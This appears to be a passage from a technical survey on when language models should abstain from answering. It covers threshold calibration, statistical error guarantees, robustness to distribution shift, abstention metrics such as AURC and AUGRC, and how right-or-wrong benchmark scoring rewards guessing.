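A target of 20% wrong can accept more answers than setting t = 0.8. The target applies to the average, so very safe answers can offset answers that are less than 80% likely to be right. The cost rule judges each answer separately and rejects any that fall below 80%. In the example, the target allows the top five answers, whose utility at t = 0.8 is zero, whereas the cost rule allows only the top two. Franc and colleagues prove that if the true chance of error is known for every question, all three approaches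 (cost, target risk and fixed coverage) lead to a threshold on that chance. They differ only in where the threshold falls.

Selective risk can also rise and then fall as the system answers more questions. In the example it is 0% for the top two, 33% for the top three, 25% for the top four and 20% for the top five. A search that starts from the strictest threshold and stops when risk first exceeds the limit would never reach the top five.

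### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

One mistake in five answers is an observed error rate of 20%, but with so few answers the true rate could be much higher. The 95% upper confidence limit is 66%. A threshold meant to guarantee a maximum error rate has to account for this uncertainty.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) introduced a method called selection with guaranteed risk. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the answers and the mistakes among them, then finds the error rate b at which the probability of so few mistakes would be only δ, a small number. With δ = 0.05, ten mistakes in 100 answers give a b of about 0.16. The method accepts a threshold if b is below the target error rate. Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, so the method tries only about log₂ m of them for m labelled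 examples and divides δ among them.

In one test of this method on image classifiers, using the CIFAR-10 dataset with about 5,000 labelled images, a 1% error target and δ = 0.001, the classifier still labelled 79% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of bound for question answering and keeps the most permissive threshold that passes. Kotte and *SHIFT-JEV* instead test thresholds from strict to permissive and stop at the first failure, which avoids dividing δ among the thresholds.

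Even for a single threshold fixed in advance, these guarantees require 14 answers without a mistake to certify an error rate of at most 20% with 95% confidence, and 59 to certify at most 5%. That's why no threshold passes on the ten questions. The result also depends on which bound is used. In Kotte's tests of 716 configurations at strict targets, Hoeffding's bound, a simple one, certified a threshold in 51, and a tighter bound based on sequential betting did so in 80. Most of the rest failed because the models made too many mistakes for the target.

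Conformal methods usually give a weaker guarantee, but can let the system answer more questions. They control the error rate on average over the labelled sets the operator might have drawn, rather than for the particular threshold chosen. The standard version, conformal risk control, requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold becomes stricter. Lin and Dong explain why abstention doesn't meet this requirement. They use a loss of −α for each right answer given, 1 − α for each wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which averages zero or less exactly when selective risk is within the target α. (This is the utility rule with its sign reversed and t = 1 − α.) A stricter threshold can move this loss in either direction, because withholding a right answer raises it and withholding a wrong one lowers it.

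To fix this, they accept a threshold only if it and every stricter threshold satisfy the condition, with a small safety margin. The guarantee holds only as the labelled set becomes very large. With a 15% target, the error rate averaged 14.3% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 13.8% on medical multiple-choice questions. The systems answered 46.2% and 58.7% of the questions, respectively, about 6 and 7 percentage points more than with a Hoeffding bound.

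Such methods can exceed their target error rate when the labelled set is small. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines LEC, an earlier rule that takes the most permissive threshold satisfying the average condition. The paper constructs a population in which LEC has a true error rate of 20.8% with 25 labelled questions and a 20% target. The paper's own method starts from a threshold that passed a separate safety check with room to spare, then relaxes it to allow a limited number of additional answers.

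The new method can greatly reduce coverage. On TriviaQA with a 20% error target, Qwen2.5-32B answered 63.8% of the questions with LEC, with 20.2% wrong, and 39.0% with the new method, with 10.4% wrong. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, coverage fell from 34.7% to 0.4%. Learn then Test, an older procedure whose guarantee covers the particular threshold chosen, gave higher coverage than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons, so an average guarantee doesn't always allow more questions to be answered.

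| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv; *COIN* | The chosen threshold meets the target, with probability 1 − δ | Labelled and future questions are independent draws from one population |
| Lin and Dong | The average error rate meets the target in the limit of many labelled questions | Questions are exchangeable (their order carries no information), and risk changes smoothly enough with the threshold |
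| Wang, Ye and colleagues | The average error rate meets the target, with probability 1 − δ over the safety check | Independent draws from one population, separate data for the safety check, and no tied scores |

With all of these methods, the guarantee holds even if the score is poor, although a poor score lowers coverage. The guarantee covers only errors as the labels define them, so one based on exact match may not hold for answers that people would call wrong.

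### Testing on fresh questions

A threshold chosen for its results on one labelled set tends to do slightly worse on new questions from the same source, and can do much worse on questions from a different source. The operator should therefore measure coverage, selective risk and utility on questions that were not used to choose the threshold.

Bakman and colleagues measured this for 19 scores, using Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They chose thresholds on 500 calibration questions and tested them on 1,000 others, repeating everything with five random seeds. They measured success by recall, the share of wrong answers that the threshold catches. For each target recall from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, they found the matching threshold on the calibration questions and recorded how far recall on the test questions was from the target. The average recall error is the average of these gaps.

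The test questions below come from TriviaQA, and the calibration questions come from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real search queries) or GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The figures are for Llama-3-8B. Eccentricity measures how far the sampled answers spread around their common center, and MARS is a score based on token probabilities, with more weight on the words that matter most to the answer.

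| Score | Calibrated on TriviaQA | Calibrated on Natural Questions | Calibrated on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| Average token probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
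| INSIDE (from hidden states) | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |

When the calibration questions came from TriviaQA, 17 of the 19 scores had an error below 0.05, but when they came from GSM8K, 15 had an error above 0.10. P(True) was slightly better than eccentricity with TriviaQA but far worse with GSM8K, so testing only on familiar questions would have favored P(True), the less robust score. An average error of 0.255 means an operator who aims to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only about 55%.

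The results for GPT-4o-mini were less consistent. Its errors with TriviaQA calibration were mostly higher than Llama's, ranging from 0.048 to 0.123, and several scores had lower errors when calibrated on Natural Questions. Calibrating on GSM8K instead of TriviaQA raised the error for P(True) from 0.123 to 0.200 but lowered it for eccentricity from 0.057 to 0.050. Only MARS, semantic entropy and two versions of eccentricity stayed below 0.10 across both models and all three calibration sets. Using mathematics problems to set a threshold for trivia is an extreme case, but the Natural Questions results show that switching between two sets of factual questions can also affect the error.

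Statistical guarantees don't help when the data comes from a new source, because the change violates their main assumption. Kotte applied thresholds guaranteed on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's overall error rate on the new data was above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of them. Smaller changes can be harmless. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers, stayed broadly on target on a similar set, FactScore.

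Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a BERT model on the SQuAD reading dataset and tested it on an equal mix of questions from SQuAD and a dataset not used in training. The model's probabilities were overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so a single threshold let through too many wrong answers to those questions.

They then trained a small classifier to predict mistakes from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Its training data included 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from a third dataset. Averaged over 20 pairs of datasets, the system could answer 56.1% of the test questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48.2% when it used the raw probabilities and 53.7% when the classifier was trained on SQuAD alone. Including unfamiliar questions in the training data therefore helped,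 even though they came from a different dataset than the unfamiliar questions in the test. A perfect uncertainty score would have let the system answer 74.9%, so the classifier closed less than a third of the gap between the raw probabilities and a perfect score.

### Monitoring the threshold in use

After launch, the abstention rate and the spread of confidence scores are easy to track because they need no labels. A sudden change in either suggests that the questions or the system have changed. Neither measure can detect a rise in confident mistakes, so someone also has to label a regular sample of the answers given. Labelling some withheld answers too will show whether the threshold has become too strict. Any change to the model, the prompt or the document collection is a reason to repeat the calibration.

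An operator also needs a plan for the period before new labels arrive. *SHIFT-JEV* prepares one threshold on familiar data and another on data chosen to imitate a shift, then applies the more cautious one after a drift alarm. Kotte adjusted the threshold continuously in response to observed errors, but missed the target in the same 14 of 16 transfers at all seven adjustment speeds tested. A monitor that received feedback on every question, and required evidence that the target was being met, correctly certified none of the 16.

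### Training the model to decide

Instead of comparing a score with a threshold, an operator could state t in the prompt and train the model to decide whether to answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, published in October 2026, compares the two approaches using Qwen3-14B and the utility rule above. The score-based systems used either P(True) or a learned selector, which was a copy of the model with a small trained add-on that judged whether an answer was right. The researchers trained the selector on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions and calibrated both scores on separate TriviaQA questions.

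The other approach was reinforcement learning, which samples several responses to a question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers tried four variants with three random seeds each. The results below are averages over t = 0.65 and t = 0.85, neither of which appeared in this training.

| Method | TriviaQA utility | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | NQ-Open utility |
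|---|---|---|---|---|
| t in the prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| P(True), raw | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 |
| P(True), calibrated | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Learned selector, calibrated | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

Calibration alone changed P(True) from harmful to useful on TriviaQA, although its AUROC stayed at 0.779. The selector did better than calibrated P(True) with every seed, and its advantage was 0.018 (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026). The selector's AUROC was 0.852. Most of its extra coverage came at t = 0.85, where calibrated P(True) released only two of 2,000 answers.

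On NQ-Open, every method did worse than never answering. The selector's AUROC there was 0.787, well above the 0.648 of P(True), but it had been calibrated on TriviaQA and was poorly calibrated on NQ-Open. At t = 0.85, utility turns negative if more than 15% of the answers given are wrong, and 33.8% were marked wrong. Some of these were probably mislabelled, since exact match rejected valid answers. After a partial human review, the selector's utility rose to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether answering was worthwhile.

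The differences between the reinforcement learning variants were inconclusive, partly because results varied so much between seeds. The study suggests one difficulty is that raising t has no effect on training when every sampled response to a question is an answer, because all the scores fall by the same amount and the training method uses only differences within the group.

He, He and colleagues (2026) had more success later the same month in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, using 30,000 training examples instead of about 500 questions. They found that GRPO, a widely used training method, hides the size of the penalty in another way. It divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, so in a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions, a penalty of 9 points has the same effect as a penalty of 1. They removed this division. They also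 began with the penalty t/(1 − t) and gradually moved to the milder 1 − t and −t rule, because the large penalties made training unstable. When they used the milder rule throughout, the model did not learn to distinguish between values of t. This may help explain the weak results of the earlier study, which also used that rule.

With the full method, a four-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions when the prompt set an accuracy target of 10%, and on 49% when the target was 90%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target. A larger model met its targets almost exactly when He and colleagues pooled all eight benchmarks, but on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, its accuracy was on average 37 percentage points below target. An accuracy target in the prompt therefore needs to be tested on new questions, like any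 other threshold.

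## Scoring a system that may abstain

When a system may abstain, each question has one of four outcomes. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) labels them A to D.

| | Model's answer is right | Model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System answers | A | C |
| System abstains | B | D |

Some papers label outcome B "abstained, correct", meaning that the system withheld a correct answer. This label is easy to misread as meaning a correct decision to abstain, which is outcome D.

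The evaluator has to see the withheld answer to tell B from D. This is easy when the system uses a separate score to decide whether to abstain, because the model has already written an answer. If the model itself replies "I don't know", there is no answer to check, and the evaluator knows only the total of B and D.

### Four metrics and two trivial systems

Feng and colleagues use four metrics:

- Reliable accuracy, A / (A + C), is the share of the system's answers that are right. It equals 1 minus selective risk.
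- Effective reliability, (A − C) / (A + B + C + D), gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, and averages over all questions.
- Abstain accuracy, (A + D) / (A + B + C + D), is the share of good decisions, counting both right answers given and wrong answers withheld.
- Abstain F1 is the harmonic mean of abstain precision, D / (B + D), and abstain recall, D / (C + D). Precision is the share of abstentions that withheld a wrong answer, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the system withheld.

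With a threshold of 0.65, the system in the ten-question example answers the top five questions. The table compares this with a stricter threshold and with two systems that use no score.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Reliable accuracy | Effective reliability | Abstain accuracy | Abstain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.65 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Threshold 0.90 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
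| Always answer | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | undefined | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Reliable accuracy is highest at the threshold of 0.90, where the system answers only two questions. A system can often raise this metric by answering fewer questions, so it is hard to interpret without coverage.

Always abstaining gets an F1 of 0.67, not far below the 0.77 of the stricter threshold. The formula for F1 leaves out A, so giving a right answer helps the score only because withholding it would have lowered the score. If the model gets a share e of all questions wrong, a system that never answers has an F1 of 2e / (1 + e), which is 0.89 when the model is wrong 80% of the time.

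Effective reliability is 0 for a system that never answers, so a negative value means that abstaining on everything would have been better. It equals twice the utility from the previous section at t = 0.5, so one mistake cancels one right answer. If a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good, utility at a higher t is the better metric.

Abstain accuracy is harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues describe it as independent of how well the model answers questions, but the formulas show otherwise. Since C + D is the number of questions the model gets wrong,

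abstain accuracy = effective reliability + the model's error rate

In the example, 0.80 = 0.30 + 0.50. For one model on one set of questions, the two metrics always rank thresholds in the same order. Across models or datasets, their rankings can differ because abstain accuracy starts from a higher baseline for a model that makes more mistakes.

A system that never answers can get a high abstain accuracy and F1 if the underlying model is usually wrong. Feng and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on Knowledge Crosswords, a set of questions that require several linked facts. The published figures imply that the model got only about 10 to 12% of the questions right, so a system that never answered would have had an abstain accuracy of about 0.89 and an F1 of about 0.94. The best abstention method reached 0.805 and 0.889. Effective reliability was negative for every method tested,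 while a system that never answered would have scored zero.

Any report of abstain accuracy or F1 should include the results for always answering and always abstaining. The better of the two has an abstain accuracy equal to the larger of the model's accuracy and its error rate.

### Metrics that pick different winners

Feng and colleagues compared existing ways of abstaining with two new ones, using models that are now old. In one of the new methods, COMPETE, other models write alternative answers, each with a passage supporting it. The original model then answers the question again several times, each time with one of these passages in its prompt. If its answer changes in most of these attempts, the system abstains.

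The self-consistency threshold, an existing method, samples several chains of reasoning and abstains if too few of them reach the most common answer. The two methods gave these results with ChatGPT on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last three rows are calculated from the published metrics.

| | COMPETE | Self-consistency threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable accuracy | 0.947 | 0.766 |
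| Effective reliability | 0.306 | 0.424 |
| Abstain accuracy | 0.602 | 0.743 |
| Coverage | 34% | 80% |
| Wrong answers given, share of all questions | 2% | 19% |
| Right answers withheld, share of all questions | 38% | 7% |

COMPETE is almost always right when it answers, but it withholds more right answers than it gives. Its abstain accuracy is lower than the 0.690 achieved by asking ChatGPT to state its confidence, a method that answered about 99% of the questions. But COMPETE has a higher abstain F1 than the self-consistency threshold, 0.583 against about 0.51, because it abstains on nearly all the questions it would have answered wrongly.

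Which of the two methods is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. Their utilities are equal at t ≈ 0.63, where a wrong answer does about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. COMPETE is better above that point and the self-consistency threshold is better below it. Feng and colleagues likewise recommend COMPETE where reliability matters most. Their main claim is that the new methods came first in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but they ranked the methods by reliable accuracy, which favors cautious methods.

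COMPETE also abstained most often on questions that a system should never answer. One set contained ambiguous questions, and another asked about elections in 2023, which the researchers treated as later than the models' training data. A test with only such questions can't distinguish good judgement from general caution, since always abstaining gets a perfect score. COMPETE's results on MMLU suggest that general caution explains at least part of its success. The election questions also revealed a bias in Mistral-7B, which tended to abstain less, and so guess more, when the election was in Africa or Asia.

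All four metrics treat an abstention as final, but a system can also search for more information and try again. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues had the system retrieve a document whenever Mistral-7B abstained, then either answer or abstain for good. This reduced the error rate by between 21.2% and 56.6%, depending on the dataset and the comparison. In such a system, the value of the first abstention depends on how often the search succeeds, so a fixed score of 0 may be too low.

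### Risk and coverage at every threshold

The metrics so far measure performance at one threshold. A risk–coverage curve shows performance at every threshold by plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls and the system answers more questions. The area under this curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) calls AURC the foremost metric for systems that may abstain.

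The next table shows the curves for the ten-question system and the second system from the section on AUROC. The second system also gets five questions right, and it ranks its only misplaced mistake second. The last two columns use generalized risk, which is the number of wrong answers the system gives divided by the total number of questions, here ten, including those it declines.

| Questions answered | Selective risk, first system | Selective risk, second system | Generalized risk, first system | Generalized risk, second system |
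|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 33% | 17% | 20% | 10% |
| 7 | 29% | 29% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 38% | 38% | 30% | 30% |
| 9 | 44% | 44% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Area | 0.272 | 0.306 | 0.165 | 0.165 |

The systems have the same accuracy and the same AUROC of 0.84, but the first has the better AURC. A mistake near the top of the ranking counts heavily because the system has given few other answers at that point. Zhou and colleagues derive the exact weight of a mistake as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of all answers with confidence no higher than the mistake's. The weight is 0.69 for a mistake in the middle of the ranking, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th.

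In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that this weighting makes AURC unsuitable for comparing scores. They construct an example in which one system has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than another but a better AURC. They also found a real case among image classifiers, where a few very confident mistakes outweighed one method's better accuracy and ranking. The images behind those mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may also magnify labelling errors.

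Their alternative, AUGRC, is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. Moving a mistake down one place in the ranking of ten always improves AUGRC by 0.01. The same move improves AURC by 0.1 from first to second place, but by only about 0.011 from ninth to tenth. In tests on six image datasets with 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five datasets. An operator who expects to answer only the safest few questions may still want confident mistakes to count heavily. For that operator, the selective risk at the intended coverage is more informative than either area.

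Two related measures are common:

- The accuracy–rejection curve contains the same information as the risk–coverage curve. It plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share of questions the system declines. The area under it is 1 − AURC, or 0.728 for the first system.
- The prediction–rejection ratio measures how far a score improves on abstaining at random, as a share of the improvement a perfect score would bring. Random abstention gets 0 and a perfect score gets 1.

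The prediction–rejection ratio depends on the choice of curve. For the first system, it is 0.71 with the accuracy–rejection curve. With the generalized risk curve, the area is 0.25 for random abstention, 0.165 for the actual score and 0.125 for a perfect score, so the ratio is (0.25 − 0.165)/(0.25 − 0.125) = 0.68. When answers are labeled only right or wrong, the generalized risk version always equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it adds no information beyond AUROC.

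Researchers often report several of these measures together. For example, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC, AURC, and accuracy at 80% and 90% coverage. In the ten-question example, accuracy at 80% coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%.

All the areas depend only on the ranking and the labels, so a system can't improve them by abstaining more often. For the same reason, they don't measure whether the chosen threshold is good.

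### How AUROC and accuracy combine

Traub and colleagues show that AUGRC depends on only two numbers, the AUROC of the score and the accuracy (acc) of the model:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

For the ten questions, this gives 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.04 + 0.125 = 0.165, the same as the area in the table.

The formula follows from drawing two questions at random. The first term covers pairs with one right and one wrong answer where the wrong answer has the higher confidence, so the system can't give the right answer without also giving the wrong one. The second term covers pairs where both answers are wrong, so ranking them differently wouldn't help. AUGRC is half the probability of drawing either kind of pair.

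A perfect uncertainty score removes the first term but leaves the second, which only a more accurate model can reduce. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUGRC of ½(1 − acc). An accurate model with a mediocre score can therefore have a better AUGRC than a less accurate model with a good score.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | First term | Second term | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.056 | 0.031 | 0.0875 |
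| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.036 | 0.080 | 0.116 |

Model 2 has a much better AUROC, but model 1 has a better (lower) AUGRC. Model 2 would need an AUROC of about 0.97 to match model 1's AUGRC. The lower AUGRC is a sound reason to prefer model 1 overall, but it doesn't prove that model 1 is better at every threshold. An operator whose system answers only a small share of questions should still compare the two models at that coverage. Later sections describe published cases in which AUROC and abstention results differ.

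### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many benchmarks report only the share of all questions answered correctly, A / (A + B + C + D). Guessing instead of abstaining can raise this share but never lower it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes this point as part of a wider argument. It explains why models make factual errors after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but developers compare models on benchmarks that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave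 partial credit, though its grading guide could rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a made-up claim.

OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses two OpenAI models to illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows can be derived from the others.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
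| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Reliable accuracy | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Effective reliability | −0.04 | −0.51 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the other model, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse their ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, both models score lower than a system that never answers.

The remedy covered in the previous section is to state the penalty in the instructions. If the penalty were hidden, developers would have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no imperfect model would be best for every penalty. Stating it lets a single model adapt to any penalty, and evaluators can check whether the model does so by comparing its accuracy and error rate at different values of t. The researchers want this change in established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests models on software repairs.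 They doubt that new hallucination tests will help much while the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

Later papers support parts of the argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about right-or-wrong grading and adds that training can also reward confident, wordy answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested incentives directly by rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during training. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. This is evidence that models respond to the scoring rule used in training, but it's weaker evidence that public benchmarks cause the problem, since developers don't have to train on a benchmark's scoring rule.

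People also disagree about which tasks should carry penalties. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, accepts the argument for penalties on factual questions but says that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as coding. Penalizing a failed attempt makes little sense if a program's tests can easily catch it, but the case for penalties is stronger when nobody will check the answer.

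Penalties also increase the effect of labelling errors on a model's score. When exact match rejects a valid answer, as happened in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, the model loses 1 point under right-or-wrong grading. At t = 0.9, it loses that point and also receives a penalty of 9, a difference of 10 points. A benchmark with large penalties therefore needs more accurate labels than one without penalties.

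### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis has applied a penalty in its test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, which measures whether models recall facts and whether they abstain when they don't know. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. Models write their answers instead of choosing from a list.

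Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three results for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and has no penalty for abstaining. It ranges from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. This is effective reliability multiplied by 100.
- The hallucination rate is incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

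The denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. This differs from both the share of all questions the model gets wrong and the share of its answers that are wrong. The Decoder, a news site, described the rate as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts", but that description leaves out abstentions and would make the rate 100% for every model.

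As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Wrong answers and abstentions together make up 21%, so its hallucination rate must be about 12/21, or 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

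A small model can do well on the hallucination rate because a low rate doesn't require knowledge. A model that never answered would have a rate of 0%, but its accuracy and net score would also be 0. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate (1%) on the earlier version of the test, while much larger models led on accuracy and overall score.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on the other nine. If it learned the answers to those nine, its accuracy would rise to 88%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%, because every remaining failure would be a wrong answer.

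This matters for Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of the ranking on accuracy and another 5% on 1 minus the hallucination rate. In this example, the two parts together would fall from 10.0 points to 8.8, even though the model gives nine more right answers and no more wrong ones. The net score would rise from 67 to 76, so it's the better summary.

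A fall in the hallucination rate is easiest to interpret when accuracy doesn't fall with it. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The newer model therefore gave far fewer wrong answers and more right ones. When the test began in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and so did worse than a system that never answered. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, because v1.1 removed questions that had become too easy.

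AA-Omniscience tests a model's own decision to abstain, not an external uncertainty score. The results include no confidence score to compare with a threshold, so each model at a given effort setting gives one risk-coverage point rather than a curve, and an AUROC can't be calculated. The test also can't separate B from D, so a low hallucination rate might come from a model that declines mostly the questions it would get wrong, or from one that also declines many it could have answered. To evaluate an external score on these questions, a researcher would have to make the model answer every one, label the answers and then apply the threshold.

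## Choosing among answers from several models

The simplest way to choose among several models' answers is to return the one with the highest confidence. *LUQ* (2024), which introduced an uncertainty score for long texts, applied this rule to biographies by different models. The chosen biographies were more factual overall than those of any single model. Picking the least uncertain answer always lowers the average uncertainty, but *LUQ* notes that it doesn't always make the answers more factual. The rule also requires running every model on every question, which calling the models in sequence can avoid.

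### Why a good AUROC is not enough

Suppose model A reports a confidence of 0.95 when right and 0.90 when wrong, while model B reports 0.60 when right and 0.30 when wrong. Both have an AUROC of 1. But A's lowest confidence is higher than B's highest, so the rule always returns A's answer.

| Which model is right | A's confidence | B's confidence | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 0.60 | A's, right |
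| Only A | 0.95 | 0.30 | A's, right |
| Only B | 0.90 | 0.60 | A's, wrong |
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.30 | A's, wrong |

Suppose A is right on 60% of questions, B is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. The rule then gets 60% right, which is worse than using B alone. An oracle, an imaginary selector that picks a right answer whenever either model gives one, would get 88%. Pooling the two models' answers lowers AUROC from 1 to 0.69.

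A test of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, gave a very similar result. In *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) tried 34 confidence scores on 24 groups of models and 20 datasets. One group paired GLM-4.6V-Flash with a version of Qwen3.5-9B that reasons before answering. The table shows the results for two versions of P(True). The second version uses the probability of the word "True" or "False" where it appears in the model's reply.

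| | MMMU (exam questions) | MathVista (mathematics) | OCRBench (reading text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM alone | 62.5 | 71.4 | 85.7 |
| Qwen alone | 67.7 | 81.7 | 87.9 |
| Highest P(True), first version | 62.4 | 71.4 | 85.7 |
| Highest P(True), second version | 70.7 | 83.8 | 88.9 |

The first version's results are almost identical to GLM's, so the rule must have chosen GLM's answer nearly every time, although Qwen was the better model. The second version beat both models. But when the researchers paired GLM with a version of Qwen that doesn't reason before answering, the second version scored 66.7 on MMMU, less than the 72.3 Qwen scored alone.

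### Putting the scores on one scale

One remedy is to calibrate each model on labelled questions. In the example with A and B, A is always right when its score is 0.95 and always wrong when it is 0.90, so calibration would replace these scores with 1 and 0. B's scores would also become 1 and 0, and the rule would then do as well as the oracle.

Labelling is the main work in calibrating several models. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the log-odds of every confidence by one fitted number, the temperature. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted it on 1,000 questions, and *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) used 500 per language. At 500 per language, calibrating three models in ten languages would take 5,000 questions and 15,000 labelled answers. Using the English temperature for other languages requires fewer labels, but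 in *Lost in Translation* it overcorrected and left models 2.1 percentage points underconfident on average. For two of the models, no single temperature helped.

Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, which matters for a very overconfident model. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, is more flexible. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied both to the stated confidence of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on mathematics problems. Calibration error fell from 0.278 to 0.142 with temperature scaling and to 0.008 with isotonic regression.

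Dey, Merugu and Kaveri (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Fusion*, use labels more simply. They measure each model's accuracy on a labelled 10% of the data, multiply it by the model's confidence in its current answer, and return the answer with the highest product. They report that this works better than using accuracy or confidence alone. But in the example with A and B, the system still returns A's wrong answer when only B is right, because A's product is 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54 and B's is 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42.

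Their results also show that an uncertainty score's AUROC on each model separately is a poor guide to how well the score selects among the models' answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than average token probability for four of the six models. But selecting answers by semantic entropy got only 51.3% of the questions right, compared with 56.5% for average token probability.

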